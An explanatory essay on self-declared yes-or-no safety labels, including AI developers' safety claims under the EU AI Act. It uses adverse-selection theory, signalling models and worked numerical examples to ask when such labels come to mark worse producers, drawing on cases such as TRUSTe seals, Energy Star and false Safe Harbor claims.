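# Self-declared yes-or-no safety labels: who claims them, who stays silent, and whether grades work better

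## What a self-declared yes-or-no safety label is

A self-declared yes-or-no safety label is a producer's claim that its product meets some standard of safety, which nobody outside the company checks first. A product either has the label or does not. Claims of roughly this kind appear on electrical goods, websites and "green" household products, and AI developers now make them about their systems. The labels cost little to issue, and buyers can understand them at a glance. But economists have long worried that a label any producer can claim may attract mostly those that should not have it.

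Suppose two AI developers are each deciding whether to tick a box on a form that says "this system meets the safety standard". The first has run five hundred tests in which people try to get dangerous help out of its system. A handful succeeded, and its engineers disagree about how much that matters. The second has run twenty tests, and all of them went well. The second developer will probably tick the box and the first may well leave it empty, although these results don't show that the first system is more dangerous. If each system in fact fails one test in a hundred, at random, the first developer has doubts because it tested more. The chance of seeing no failures is about 82 percent in twenty tests and less than 1 percent in five hundred.

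Someone comparing the two forms sees a tick on one and a blank on the other. The blank could mean that the system failed, or that the developer is unsure, thinks the standard is poor, or never completed the paperwork.

The first developer is a scrupulous producer, which claims the label only when it has strong evidence that the claim is true. The second is a careless producer, which claims the label whatever its evidence. Both terms describe how a company decides what to claim, not whether its product is safe. A careless producer can have a safe product by luck, and a scrupulous one can know that its product is unsafe, in which case it rightly doesn't claim the label.

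### Three dimensions of a label

Labels differ in at least three ways, which people often confuse when arguing about them. A label can be binary, like the tick-box, or graded, with several ordered levels, a score, or separate statements on separate points. It can be self-declared or verified by an independent party before or soon after the producer makes the claim. It can be voluntary or required by law as a condition of sale.

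Environmental labels show the first two dimensions well, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) long sorted them into numbered types. ISO's 2019 brochure *Environmental labels* describes three. A Type I label is a logo that a certifier awards to products that meet a set of criteria, such as the Nordic Swan, the official ecolabel of the Nordic countries. A Type II label is the producer's own claim, such as "recyclable" or "compostable". A Type III declaration gives measured data on a product's environmental effects over its whole life, much as a nutrition label lists fat and sugar, and ISO requires independent verification of the data.

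ISO has since dropped the numbers. Its new standard for the third class removes the "Type I, II, III" language, according to EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026), though the old names remain in use. ISO has also tightened the rules for self-declared claims. Its *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026) requires each claim to belong to a documented programme and the claimant to keep more of the evidence behind it. Self-declared claims are still made without independent certification, according to *ISO 14021:2026, Self-declared Environmental Claims* from ANSI, the American national standards body.

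CE marking supplies the third dimension. The letters "CE" are compulsory on toys, machinery, medical devices and many other goods sold in the European Union, but they are initially the manufacturer's own statement. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance explains that no central EU body grants permission to use the mark. For some products, the manufacturer may do the assessment alone. For others, typically the riskier ones, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. In both cases, national authorities can check later and demand the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years.

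So the same two letters are used for both self-declared and verified labels. The only visible difference is that a verified label has a four-digit number beside the mark, which identifies the notified body. Few shoppers probably look for it.

| Label | Binary or graded | Self-declared or verified | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan (Type I) | Binary | Verified | Voluntary |
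| Producer's own environmental claim (Type II) | Mostly binary | Self-declared | Voluntary |
| Environmental product declaration (Type III) | Graded | Verified | Usually voluntary |
| CE marking without a notified body | Binary | Self-declared | Required |
| CE marking with a notified body | Binary | Verified | Required |
| The tick-box in the example above | Binary | Self-declared | Voluntary |

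The table shows that a Type III declaration differs from a Type II claim in two ways, because it reports numbers and has a verifier. If buyers learn more from the declaration, either difference could be the reason, so comparing the two classes cannot show whether grades work better than a yes or no.

Verification also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

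What it means when a producer doesn't claim a label depends on whether the label is voluntary. If it is voluntary, a producer can decline it and keep selling, and buyers can compare labelled products with unlabelled ones. If the law requires it, a producer that cannot honestly claim it has to stay off the market, fix the product or pay for more tests. Over-claiming, which is claiming the label for a product that does not meet the standard, can happen in either case. Under-claiming, which is failing to claim it for a product that meets the standard, is much harder to see when the label is compulsory, because the product is mostly then delayed or never sold.

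EU law now treats voluntary and required self-declared labels very differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) defines a sustainability label as a voluntary mark, and prohibits any such mark that has neither a third-party certification scheme nor a public authority behind it. The ban has applied since 27 September 2026, according to EU Ecolabel's *EmpCo Directive to combat greenwashing*. A company can still make a specific claim itself, for example that all the energy used to produce its packaging is renewable, as long as the claim is not misleading. But it can no longer design its own green leaf and print it on the box. Self-declaration remains the ordinary route to a CE mark for many products. The two positions are compatible, since a false CE mark exposes the manufacturer to product-safety authorities that can demand its file, but they suggest that legislators trust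 a self-declared mark only when there is some enforcement behind it.

AI developers make several claims of the same family:

- Signing a code. A company puts its name to a code of practice, and the public sees a list of signatories. This is a promise about the company's conduct more than a claim about any one product.
- Declaring a system outside the high-risk class. The EU's AI Act treats systems for certain sensitive uses, in areas such as hiring and education, as high-risk, but a provider may judge that its own system poses no significant risk and so escapes the class. It must document that judgement and register the system, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.
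- Declaring a model below a danger threshold. A developer states that a new model lacks some hazardous ability, for instance the ability to give real help to someone who is building a biological weapon.

Systems that stay in the high-risk class will carry the CE mark, which can be digital if users reach the system through a screen, according to the European Commission's *Article 48* page. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, with biometrics the main exception, providers must check their own technical documentation and quality management without a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this procedure "internal control". These classification rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, so there is no record yet of how providers behave under them.

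### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

These labels matter mainly because buyers cannot judge the safety of many products by inspecting them. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), a study of the privacy and trust seals that websites display, describes problems that visitors to an unfamiliar site cannot check for in advance. The site may send junk mail after they register, install harmful software after they download a program, or fail to deliver goods after they pay. Environmental qualities can be even harder to judge, since a buyer may never find out whether the factory used resources sparingly.

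It is hard to judge an AI system's safety from experience because serious failures are rare. Suppose one system fails badly once in ten thousand uses and another fails badly once in a thousand. After a hundred uses, the owner of the first has a 99 percent chance of having seen no serious failure, and the owner of the second has a chance of about 90 percent. Most owners of either system would report that it works fine, even though the second is ten times as dangerous.

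With the most advanced AI systems, much of the relevant evidence is also secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details of how a company builds and safeguards a model are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Published results often leave out the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. The researchers conclude that publishing more would not by itself give outsiders well-founded trust, and that outsiders are right to be wary of companies "checking their own homework". Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some stake in that conclusion, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless. Many of the people a failure would harm are not customers, and they have even less chance to examine the evidence.

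### Adverse selection, and two things it is not

Adverse selection is the pattern in which worse producers are more likely than better ones to take up an offer. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'", named after American slang for bad used cars. Only the owner of a used car knows how good it is, so all cars of the same model and age sell at one price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

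Akerlof gave a numerical version in which the market disappears. Quality is measured in thousands of dollars and spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner will sell a car of quality *x* for *x* or more, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5*x*. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or below, whose average quality is *p*/2. A buyer who cannot tell these cars apart will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Raising the price above 2 does not help, because every car is already for sale at 2. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

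In insurance, the buyer has the hidden knowledge. If an insurer cannot tell reckless drivers from cautious ones, it has to charge both the same premium. That premium is cheap for the reckless and expensive for the cautious, so the customers who buy the most cover are those who will cost the insurer the most. Annuities, which pay an income until death, attract people who expect to live a long time, and a study that Edelman cites found that people who buy annuities do outlive those who do not.

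The pattern does not always appear. Another study in the same review found no link between how much insurance novice drivers in France bought and how often they claimed. One plausible reason is that novices do not yet know whether they are bad drivers, so they have no private knowledge to act on.

Akerlof's seller knows that the car is a lemon, but a developer that has hardly tested its system is more like the novice driver, because it does not know how safe the system is. If adverse selection arises among such developers, the cause must be something other than private knowledge of quality, probably differences in how much evidence each company requires before it makes a claim. The tick-box would then mainly sort companies by how careful they are. It would sort products by safety only to the extent that careless companies also tend to build less safe products. That link is plausible, since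 a company that skips tests will miss the faults they would have exposed, but it is an assumption that evidence could overturn.

Moral hazard is a different problem, though it can also result in bad products. It arises when people take less care once they have protection or approval, as when a driver buys full insurance and then parks in riskier streets, or a developer earns a label and then cuts its testing budget. To tell the two problems apart, one would check the quality of the products just before they got the label. The cause is selection if they were already worse than the rest, and moral hazard if they were no worse then but declined afterwards. The remedies differ because a check before the label is granted does little about later decline. The CE mark covers only the product's condition when it went on the market. AI systems can change considerably after that, and the AI Act requires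 a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned and documented at the start.

A producer commits fraud when it claims the label knowing that its product fails the standard. Adverse selection does not require a lie. The reckless driver who buys insurance has deceived nobody, and the developer with twenty clean tests may sincerely believe its claim. Over-claiming includes both fraud and false claims by producers that never checked. A penalty for knowingly false claims may deter fraud but have no effect on producers that don't know their claims are false, whether or not they deliberately avoided finding out. Fraud also doesn't always lead to adverse selection, because the label is still worth having if only a few of many labelled products are fraudulent and the rest are good.

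### Three claims to test

The suspicion about the two developers contains three separate claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

One possibility is that careless producers over-claim. Researchers can test for over-claiming fairly directly by measuring labelled products against the standard and counting how many fail. Showing that carelessness was the reason takes more evidence, because a failed product looks the same whether its maker lied, guessed or made an honest mistake.

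It is much harder to show that scrupulous producers under-claim, leaving the label off products that qualify. Somebody has to examine unlabelled products to find the ones that would qualify, and then find out why they have no label. A company may stay silent out of scruple, but also because the form costs money or its customers do not care.

The last claim is that the two habits together produce a perverse label, one that products failing the standard carry more often than products meeting it, so that the label should lower a buyer's confidence. This does not follow from the other two claims. Some careless producers may over-claim and some scrupulous ones may hold back, and the label may still be a good sign overall. Over-claiming alone cannot make a label perverse, because if every product that meets the standard carries the label, failing products can at most carry it equally often, and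 the label is at worst worthless. A label becomes perverse only if some products that meet the standard also go without it, which is why the first developer's silence matters as much as the second's tick.

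## How a label can come to mark the worse producers

A label is good news about a product only if products that meet the standard carry it more often than products that fail. Edelman derives this condition, the information test, from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Call a product "safe" if it meets the standard and "unsafe" if it doesn't, and read the bar in P(safe | label) as "given". A buyer who sees the label should then believe that the product is safe with probability

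P(safe | label) = P(safe) × P(label | safe) / P(label)

This is higher than P(safe), the buyer's estimate before seeing the label, if P(label | safe) is larger than P(label). And P(label), the share of all products that carry the label, is a weighted average of two rates:

P(label) = P(label | safe) × P(safe) + P(label | unsafe) × P(unsafe)

A rate exceeds a weighted average of itself and another rate only if it is the larger of the two. So the test comes down to

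P(label | safe) > P(label | unsafe)

Whether a label should make buyers more or less confident that a product is safe does not depend on the overall share of safe products. A label can be a reason for less confidence even where nearly everything is safe, and for more confidence even where most labelled products are dangerous.

Edelman also proves that researchers can reverse the test and ask whether labelled products are safe more often than unlabelled ones. Suppose a market has *a* safe products with the label and *b* without it, and *c* unsafe products with the label and *d* without it. Either comparison favours the label exactly when *ad* is greater than *bc*. The under-claims number *b* and the over-claims *c*, so a label is perverse when the two counts of mistakes, multiplied together, give a larger number than the two counts of correct decisions. If nobody under-claims, *bc* is zero,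 so over-claiming can make the label worthless, when *ad* is also zero, but not perverse.

### Two hundred developers

An example with invented rates shows how both mistakes together can reverse the meaning of a label. Of 100 scrupulous developers, 80 have systems that meet the standard, compared with 40 of 100 careless ones. The scrupulous developers claim the label for 50 percent of their systems that meet the standard and 5 percent of those that don't. The careless ones claim it for 90 percent of all their systems.

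| Developers | Meets standard, labelled | Meets standard, unlabelled | Fails standard, labelled | Fails standard, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous | 40 | 40 | 1 | 19 |
| Careless | 36 | 4 | 54 | 6 |
| All | 76 | 44 | 55 | 25 |

Of the 131 labelled systems, 76 (58 percent) meet the standard, compared with 44 of the 69 unlabelled systems (64 percent). The label is perverse because labelled systems are less likely to meet the standard, so a buyer with no other information should pick an unlabelled one.

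Yet among the scrupulous developers, the label is a strong sign that a system meets the standard. Forty of their 41 labelled systems do, compared with 40 of their 59 unlabelled ones. Among the careless developers the label makes no difference, since 40 percent of their systems meet the standard either way. The label becomes a bad sign only when buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, because careless developers make 90 of the 131 labelled systems but only 10 of the 69 unlabelled ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

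The result also depends on how often each group claims the label. If the scrupulous developers claimed it in 80 percent of the cases where they qualify, instead of 50, then 65 percent of labelled systems would meet the standard, compared with only 44 percent of unlabelled ones. The result reverses once their rate passes about 58 percent. It would also reverse if the careless developers claimed the label in fewer than about 77 percent of cases. So the label marks the worse producers only if scrupulous developers often hold back and careless ones often over-claim.

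Rates like these depend on five premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

### The label pays

Careless producers will claim a label only if it benefits them. Edelman points out that companies can measure this benefit by showing a seal to some visitors at random and hiding it from others. The company TRUSTe sold seals for up to $7,999 a year, and hundreds of websites kept renewing theirs, which suggests that they found the seals worth having.

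But if labelled products are no better than others, buyers should learn to ignore the label, producers should stop claiming it, and the scheme should disappear. A label that marks worse products should disappear even faster, because informed buyers would avoid it and any producer could gain by removing it. A merely worthless label might linger if it costs nothing, since producers would have no reason to remove it.

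Edelman offers two reasons why bad labels survive anyway. Some buyers may learn slowly, judging a label by the products that carried it in the past. Dishonest producers who join later then benefit from the reputation that honest producers gave the label at the start. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation, because trustworthy companies founded it as an alternative to threatened privacy regulation, and sites with more controversial practices joined afterwards. If slow learning is the explanation, the average quality of labelled products should fall over time. Alternatively, some buyers may be naive and never learn. The label is then profitable as long as the extra profit from these buyers exceeds its cost, so a few of them would be enough for a self-declared label that costs almost nothing.

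### Claims are cheap and seldom checked

TRUSTe was an outside body, but it relied mainly on websites' self-assessments and on complaints from users. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two seals in ten years. It concluded that none of 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 on required a member to change its practices or privacy statement.

However, a false claim may carry a cost even if it is unchecked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three sources of such costs: penalties if a later audit exposes the claim, the effort of falsifying the evidence, and people's dislike of lying itself, which shows up in experiments. In the model, a sender knows its own quality and wants the receiver to think it is higher. The sender's cost rises as its claim moves further from the truth, and a number *k* sets how steeply it rises.

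Nearly everybody in the model exaggerates. In Kartik's main example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and exaggerating lowers the sender's payoff by *k* times the square of the exaggeration. The sender can be thought of as a seller who wants buyers to act as if quality were 0.25 higher than it is. When *k* is 0.5, the equations imply that a seller of quality 0.40 claims 0.80, and every seller above about 0.46 claims the maximum of 1. When *k* is 2.5, the seller of quality 0.40 claims only 0.50, and only sellers above about 0.85 claim the maximum. A higher *k* therefore makes claims more informative, but buyers still can't distinguish among the sellers who claim the maximum.

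Buyers in this model know how much sellers exaggerate and discount each claim accordingly, so exaggeration doesn't mislead them. But they would underrate a seller who told the truth. With *k* at 0.5, they would take an honest claim of 0.40 to mean a quality of 0.12.

Kartik also lets the seller stay silent at no cost. In the resulting equilibria, buyers take silence as a sign of the worst possible quality, so sellers have no reason to choose it. This is a problem for the story of the scrupulous developer who leaves the box empty, because buyers who reasoned this way would assume the worst about that developer, who would then tick the box. But Kartik's sellers all know their own quality exactly and face the same cost of lying. AI developers may differ from them in both respects.

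### Producers are unsure whether they meet the standard

A scrupulous producer that qualifies for the label fails to claim it only when it is unsure whether its product meets the standard.

Suppose the standard is that a system must fail in fewer than one in a hundred attempts to misuse it. One developer claims the label after 20 clean tests in a row. Another insists on 299, the number at which a system right at the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. If each test is independent, their chances of claiming are:

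| True failure rate | Meets the standard? | Claims after 20 clean tests | Claims after 299 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | 98% | 74% |
| 0.5% | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 2% | No | 67% | 0.2% |
| 5% | No | 36% | Almost never |

The developer that insists on 299 tests rarely over-claims, but it leaves the label off 78 percent of the time when its system fails half as often as the standard allows. The developer that runs only 20 tests is close to careless, and labels two-thirds of the systems that fail twice as often as the standard allows.

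But a developer can reduce its doubt by testing more. With 3,000 tests and a rule that permits up to 20 failures, it could keep the same protection against over-claiming and still claim the label about nine times in ten for the system with a failure rate of 0.5 percent. Under-claiming on the scale of the two-hundred-developer example therefore happens only if something limits what testing can settle. The limit may be only money for ordinary faults, but it is harder to overcome for rare and severe ones. If the standard were one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to have the same confidence, and no number of tests would cover a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to try. More testing also can't remove doubt caused by a vaguely worded standard.

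### Producers differ in how much evidence they demand

If every developer used the same rule, a blank would mean much the same from all of them, and the label would suggest a safer system, since safer systems pass more tests. The argument that the label marks worse producers holds only if some developers require 299 tests before claiming it while others claim it after 20 or none.

Competition might remove that difference. If buyers favour labelled products, a scrupulous producer loses sales whenever it doesn't claim the label, and it may lower its standard for claiming it or leave the market. Eventually every remaining producer claims the label, which is then worthless but no longer perverse. A perverse label may therefore be temporary, lasting only while some scrupulous producers still decline to claim it. They could keep declining for a long time if a false claim would harm them more than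 it would harm others, for instance because their staff would object more strongly.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in this way. Each person has a "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody was judging them, and a "gaming ability", which is how easily they can raise that action. In slides on a later version, Frankel and Kartik (2020) count willingness to cheat as part of gaming ability. Observers see only the final action, so a high one might come from a high natural action or from a lot of gaming. As the rewards grow, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Applied to labels, this means that the more a label is worth, the more it sorts producers by their readiness to claim it.

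The later version, which Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, set out in full, has a simple formula:

observed score = true quality + *m* × *β* × gaming ability

Here *β* is how strongly the observer rewards a higher score, and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate. One of their examples is a shopping site whose sellers can pay for fake reviews. If better sellers are less willing to do so, a strong enough reward makes higher scores go with lower quality. If quality and gaming ability vary equally and have a correlation of −0.5, and *m* is 1, this reversal happens once *β* exceeds 2. A score reversed in this way is the numerical counterpart of a perverse label.

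In the same equations, an observer who rewarded scores only as much as the data justified would never set *β* that high, because a score that predicts low quality deserves no reward. Even when quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated, a higher score still predicts higher quality wherever the reward matches the evidence. The reversal can therefore last only if someone keeps rewarding the score more than the evidence justifies. That could be Edelman's naive buyers and slow learners, or an organization whose purchasing rule admits only labelled products, regardless of what the label now indicates.

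Buyers could correct for exaggeration if all producers exaggerated equally, but they can't fully correct for it when producers' motives are hidden. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, draws this point from Fischer and Verrecchia's model of company earnings, in which investors don't know how much a manager gains from inflating the report and so can't subtract exactly the right amount.

Frankel and Kartik propose committing in advance to rely on the score somewhat less than the data would justify. In an example where quality and gaming ability are unrelated, a reader who ignores manipulation sets the weight *β* at 1, and the score then explains half of the variation in quality. A reader who keeps adjusting to the data settles at 0.68, where the score explains 68 percent. The best choice is 0.59, where the score explains 74 percent because people have less reason to game it. A single buyer in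 a competitive market can't make this commitment, but a regulator or a large platform perhaps could.

### Producers who demand more evidence are also safer

A blank in the example is evidence that the developer is scrupulous, but it is evidence of a safe system only if this last premise holds. Without the premise, a blank suggests that the system is unsafe, because scrupulous developers leave the label blank more often when their systems fail.

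The link has to be strong for the label to mark the worse producers. The table below keeps the claiming rates from the two-hundred-developer example and the total of 120 safe systems, but changes which developers make them.

| Scrupulous developers' systems that meet the standard | Careless developers' systems that meet it | Labelled systems that meet it | Unlabelled systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
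| 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 81% | 32% |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 69% | 46% |
| 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 63% | 54% |
| 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 58% | 64% |
| 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 53% | 74% |

When the two groups are equally safe, the label is clearly good news, even though careless developers over-claim just as freely as before. It is still good news when scrupulous developers are ahead by 70 to 50, and becomes bad news only when the gap widens past about 76 to 44. A mild tendency for scrupulous developers to build safer systems would therefore weaken the label, but it would still be good news.

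There are decent reasons to expect that producers who claim a label more readily also make worse products. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products, although they do not test this. Testing also improves products if engineers fix the faults it finds, so producers who demand evidence before making a claim should have fewer faults as well as make fewer claims.

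Hospital quality measures offer a parallel. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared how often patients at American hospitals developed blood clots in their veins. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often, yet they recorded higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Hospitals that used more scans also recorded higher rates. The likely explanation is that hospitals that look harder find more clots, so a patient choosing by clot rate might well avoid the better hospital. This is good evidence that careful organisations can look worse because they are careful. It is weaker evidence about labels, because the hospitals weren't deciding whether to make a claim and the true number of clots is unknown.

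Research on insurance has found evidence of the opposite effect. In *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, Finkelstein and McGarry studied American long-term care insurance, which covers costs such as nursing homes. They found that more cautious people were more likely to buy the insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home, so caution drew in lower-risk buyers, the reverse of adverse selection. The published version, *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), identifies two kinds of buyer. Some privately know that they are likely to need care, while others have a strong preference for being insured and need less care than insurers expect. The two groups roughly offset each other, so people with more insurance are not a higher risk overall.

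The same could happen with labels. *Moral hazard and selection for voluntary deductibles*, a study of Dutch health insurance, makes the general point that when people differ both in their risk and in their attitude to risk, the combined effect on who buys cover is unpredictable. For a label, the result depends on whether caution makes a producer more or less likely to claim it. If claiming takes a lot of paperwork, diligent companies are more likely to finish it, and if they also make safer products, the label will point to safer products. If claiming takes only ticking a box and accepting the risk of being wrong, cautious companies will stay away. A self-declared tick-box for AI safety is closer to the second case, but requiring developers to attach their test results before ticking would bring it closer to the first.

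Readiness to game a test can also go together with quality. *Stakes and Signals* (2024) uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test, in some cases for school accountability and in others for admission to top universities. When admission was at stake, the gap between richer and poorer students widened, as one would expect if wealthy families paid for test preparation. But the scores also became better at predicting how students did at college. Under the simplest reading of muddled information, they should have become worse, because that reading assumes that colleges care only about natural ability. Frankel and Kartik note that a college might also value the ability to study for a test, which could go with better performance in later classes. It is harder to see why readiness to make unsupported safety claims would go with a safer product.

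Scrupulous developers could even have less safe systems on average, if some are scrupulous because they build more dangerous ones. A company working on the most capable models has more problems to find in testing, and more reason to hesitate before claiming the label, than one that sells a simple customer-service bot and ticks every box without reading it. In the first row of the table, which represents such a market, 81 percent of labelled systems meet the standard and only 32 percent of unlabelled ones do. Buyers there would do well to trust the label, even though most of the developers claiming it never checked.

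## Over-claiming: false and careless claims, and what deters them

Some producers that over-claim are lying, some never checked whether they met the standard, and others may have read a vague standard in their own favour. Buyers see the same label in each case, but the remedies differ.

A firm that knows its product fails can weigh the profit from a false claim against the risk of punishment, so more inspections or larger fines should deter it.

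A company that hasn't checked is harder to deter, because it may believe its own claim. In January 2010 the appliance maker Haier America settled a case with the US Department of Energy over four freezer models and Energy Star, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products. According to *Energy Star Program* (2010), an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Haier had concluded that a defective part might be making the freezers use more energy than it had reported. GAO doesn't suggest that Haier knew about the defect when it reported its figures. A harsher penalty for lying would not have caught the fault, though more testing might have.

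When a standard is vague, the parties may disagree about whether a claim is false. After competitors complained about the energy use of some LG Electronics refrigerators, DOE and LG agreed in 2008 on how to test them. DOE later ordered LG to take the Energy Star label off some models, and the two went to court over the test method. The remedy is a clearer standard, with a test that everyone accepts in advance.

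Green advertising has the same problem on a larger scale. Dini reports in *Fool Me if You Want* that European consumer authorities examined 344 green claims that already looked dubious in 2020 and found that 42 percent were exaggerated, false or deceptive. Consumer groups that try to expose such claims risk a defamation suit, and they often can't prove that a vague statement is untrue.

### What a false claim has to cost

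In *Greenhush and Greenwash*, Hilton (2025) works out how large a penalty has to be to stop firms from lying. The model is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions. A firm knows whether it is green or brown, and can obtain a verified label, make a self-declared claim or stay silent. A buyer sees this choice and decides whether to pay a fixed price for the product. The buyer would pay that price for a product known to be green, but not for one known to be brown.

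A self-declared claim costs both types of firm the same small amount. A verified label costs more, especially for a brown firm, which has to deceive the certifier. A brown firm that makes a false claim and sells its product also pays a penalty, including any damage to its reputation.

Suppose the price is 10, a self-declared claim costs 1 and the penalty is 6. If buyers trust claims and refuse to buy from silent firms, a brown firm gains 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 by lying. It will therefore lie, and buyers will have no reason to trust claims. If the penalty is 9, the gain falls to zero, and with any higher penalty the brown firm loses money by lying. Truthful self-declaration can hold only if

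price ≤ cost of claiming + expected penalty for a false claim

The penalty of 9 is an average over false claims that are caught and those that aren't. If the authorities catch one false claim in ten, they have to charge each firm they catch 90. If they catch one in a hundred, they have to charge 900, which is 90 times the product's price of 10.

When the penalty is too low, both types of firm may claim if buyers are optimistic enough. Suppose a green product is worth 14 to the buyer and a brown one 4. If 60 percent of firms are green, a product picked at random is worth 10 on average. Buyers will pay 10 if the green share is 60 percent or more, even though they know the claim is uninformative. If the share is lower, they won't pay 10, so brown firms can't profit by claiming too.

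Verification lowers the penalty needed to deter false claims. If a verified label costs a brown firm 5, a penalty of 6 makes a false verified claim unprofitable, since 10 − 5 − 6 = −1. Any penalty of at least 5 would be enough, compared with 9 for self-declaration. But if the verified label costs a green firm 3, that is three times the cost of a self-declared claim. Once the penalty reaches 9, self-declaration can give buyers the same information more cheaply.

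All firms in the model may also stay silent. Hilton assumes that investors who favour green production repay some of a green firm's costs if it makes its greenness public. If they repay 0.5 and a claim costs 1, a green firm that can sell its product without a claim loses 0.5 by making one. Firms can also all stay silent when buyers are so distrustful that no claim would persuade them to buy. In both cases, silence requires claiming to cost at least as much as investors repay, so the green firm would make the claim if they repaid 2.

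This silence can't make the label perverse, because brown firms are silent too. In the model, every firm knows its own type and none is penalized for a true claim, so the model leaves out the doubt that makes scrupulous producers hold back.

Careless producers are harder to deter than liars, as the example shows once doubt is added. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its product is brown, and a test costing 1 would show whether it is. With a penalty of 9, just large enough to stop a liar, claiming without testing earns the firm 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 9 = 7.2 on average. Testing first, and claiming only if the product passes, earns it 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 on average, so the firm is better off not testing.

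Testing becomes worthwhile only when the penalty reaches 14, or 29 if the chance of failure is 5 percent. The penalty must also apply to every false claim, not only to deliberate lies. But if no test could show whether the product meets the standard, a penalty above 45 would stop the firm from claiming the label, even though the product has an 80 percent chance of qualifying. Requiring a test result with every claim may be better.

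### Random inspections in a laboratory

In an experiment at the University of Bologna, Dini tested how far inspections deter sellers from lying. Half of the 308 participants, mostly students, were buyers and half were sellers. Sellers received everyday products, green or conventional, and could pass off a conventional one as green to get a higher price. Each claim had a 1 percent chance of inspection in some sessions and a 50 percent chance in others. A seller who was caught paid €0.60 and had to offer the product at the conventional price. Buyers spent real money and took the products home.

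Sellers with conventional products lied 62.6 percent of the time when the chance of inspection was 1 percent, and 38.2 percent of the time when it was 50 percent. More frequent inspections clearly reduced lying, but by less than theory predicted. On average across the products, lying should become unprofitable when the chance of inspection reaches about 33 percent, so sellers who cared only about money should mostly have lied at 1 percent and told the truth at 50 percent.

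The extra price for a green product explains some of the remaining lies. The table shows Dini's results by product and the break-even rate, the chance of inspection at which lying stops being profitable, assuming half of buyers would buy.

| Product | Extra price if green | Break-even inspection rate | False claims at 1% inspection | False claims at 50% inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | €0.35 | 16% | 35% | 20% |
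| Cotton buds | €0.50 | 24% | 63% | 22% |
| Cola | €0.70 | 32% | 48% | 37% |
| Toothpaste | €0.70 | 32% | 65% | 31% |
| Dishwashing liquid | €0.70 | 32% | 67% | 37% |
| Chocolate | €1.20 | 46% | 74% | 62% |
| Coffee | €1.60 | 54% | 74% | 57% |

Lying about coffee was profitable even with a 50 percent chance of inspection. A larger fine would have helped, since raising it from €0.60 to €1 lowers the average break-even inspection rate from 33 to 24 percent. Dini recommends that authorities focus inspections on products with a large green premium.

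About a fifth of sellers gave ethical reasons for their choices, and this group lied only around 30 percent of the time, regardless of the chance of inspection. This is the dislike of lying that Kartik includes among the deterrents to false claims.

Buyers did little to punish sellers for lying. They were willing to pay somewhat more for green-labelled products when inspections were common, an average of €2.55 rather than €2.36. But once they saw the actual prices, they bought nearly the same share of these products whether inspections were common (44 percent) or rare (43.4 percent). They had guessed fairly accurately how often sellers lied, and many bought anyway. If shoppers behave similarly, a false label can stay profitable even when they suspect it is false.

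The experiment can't show how companies would respond to a real fine, since these sellers risked only €0.60 and had no reputation to lose. It also tested only lying, because every seller knew whether the product was green.

### False claims that anyone could check

False claims of membership in the US-EU Safe Harbor scheme were easy to detect, but almost nobody faced consequences for making them. American organisations could receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. The US Department of Commerce published a list of members, so anyone could check whether a company that claimed to belong was on it.

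The consultancy Galexia did this three times and found 208 organisations falsely claiming membership in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013 (Connolly 2013, *EU/US Safe Harbor*, evidence to a European Parliament committee). By then, one in seven public claims of membership was false. Connolly told the committee that the share had been at that level for many years, so the count may have risen partly because the scheme grew. The false claimants included household names with hundreds of millions of customers, and more than a tenth of them displayed the Department of Commerce's Safe Harbor mark or its logo.

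Some of these false claims, which Connolly calls lies, were probably careless. Membership changed constantly, and more than 1,000 organisations had left the scheme permanently. If a company let its membership lapse and forgot to update its privacy policy, a claim that had been true would have become false without any intent to deceive. The counts don't separate these companies from those that never joined.

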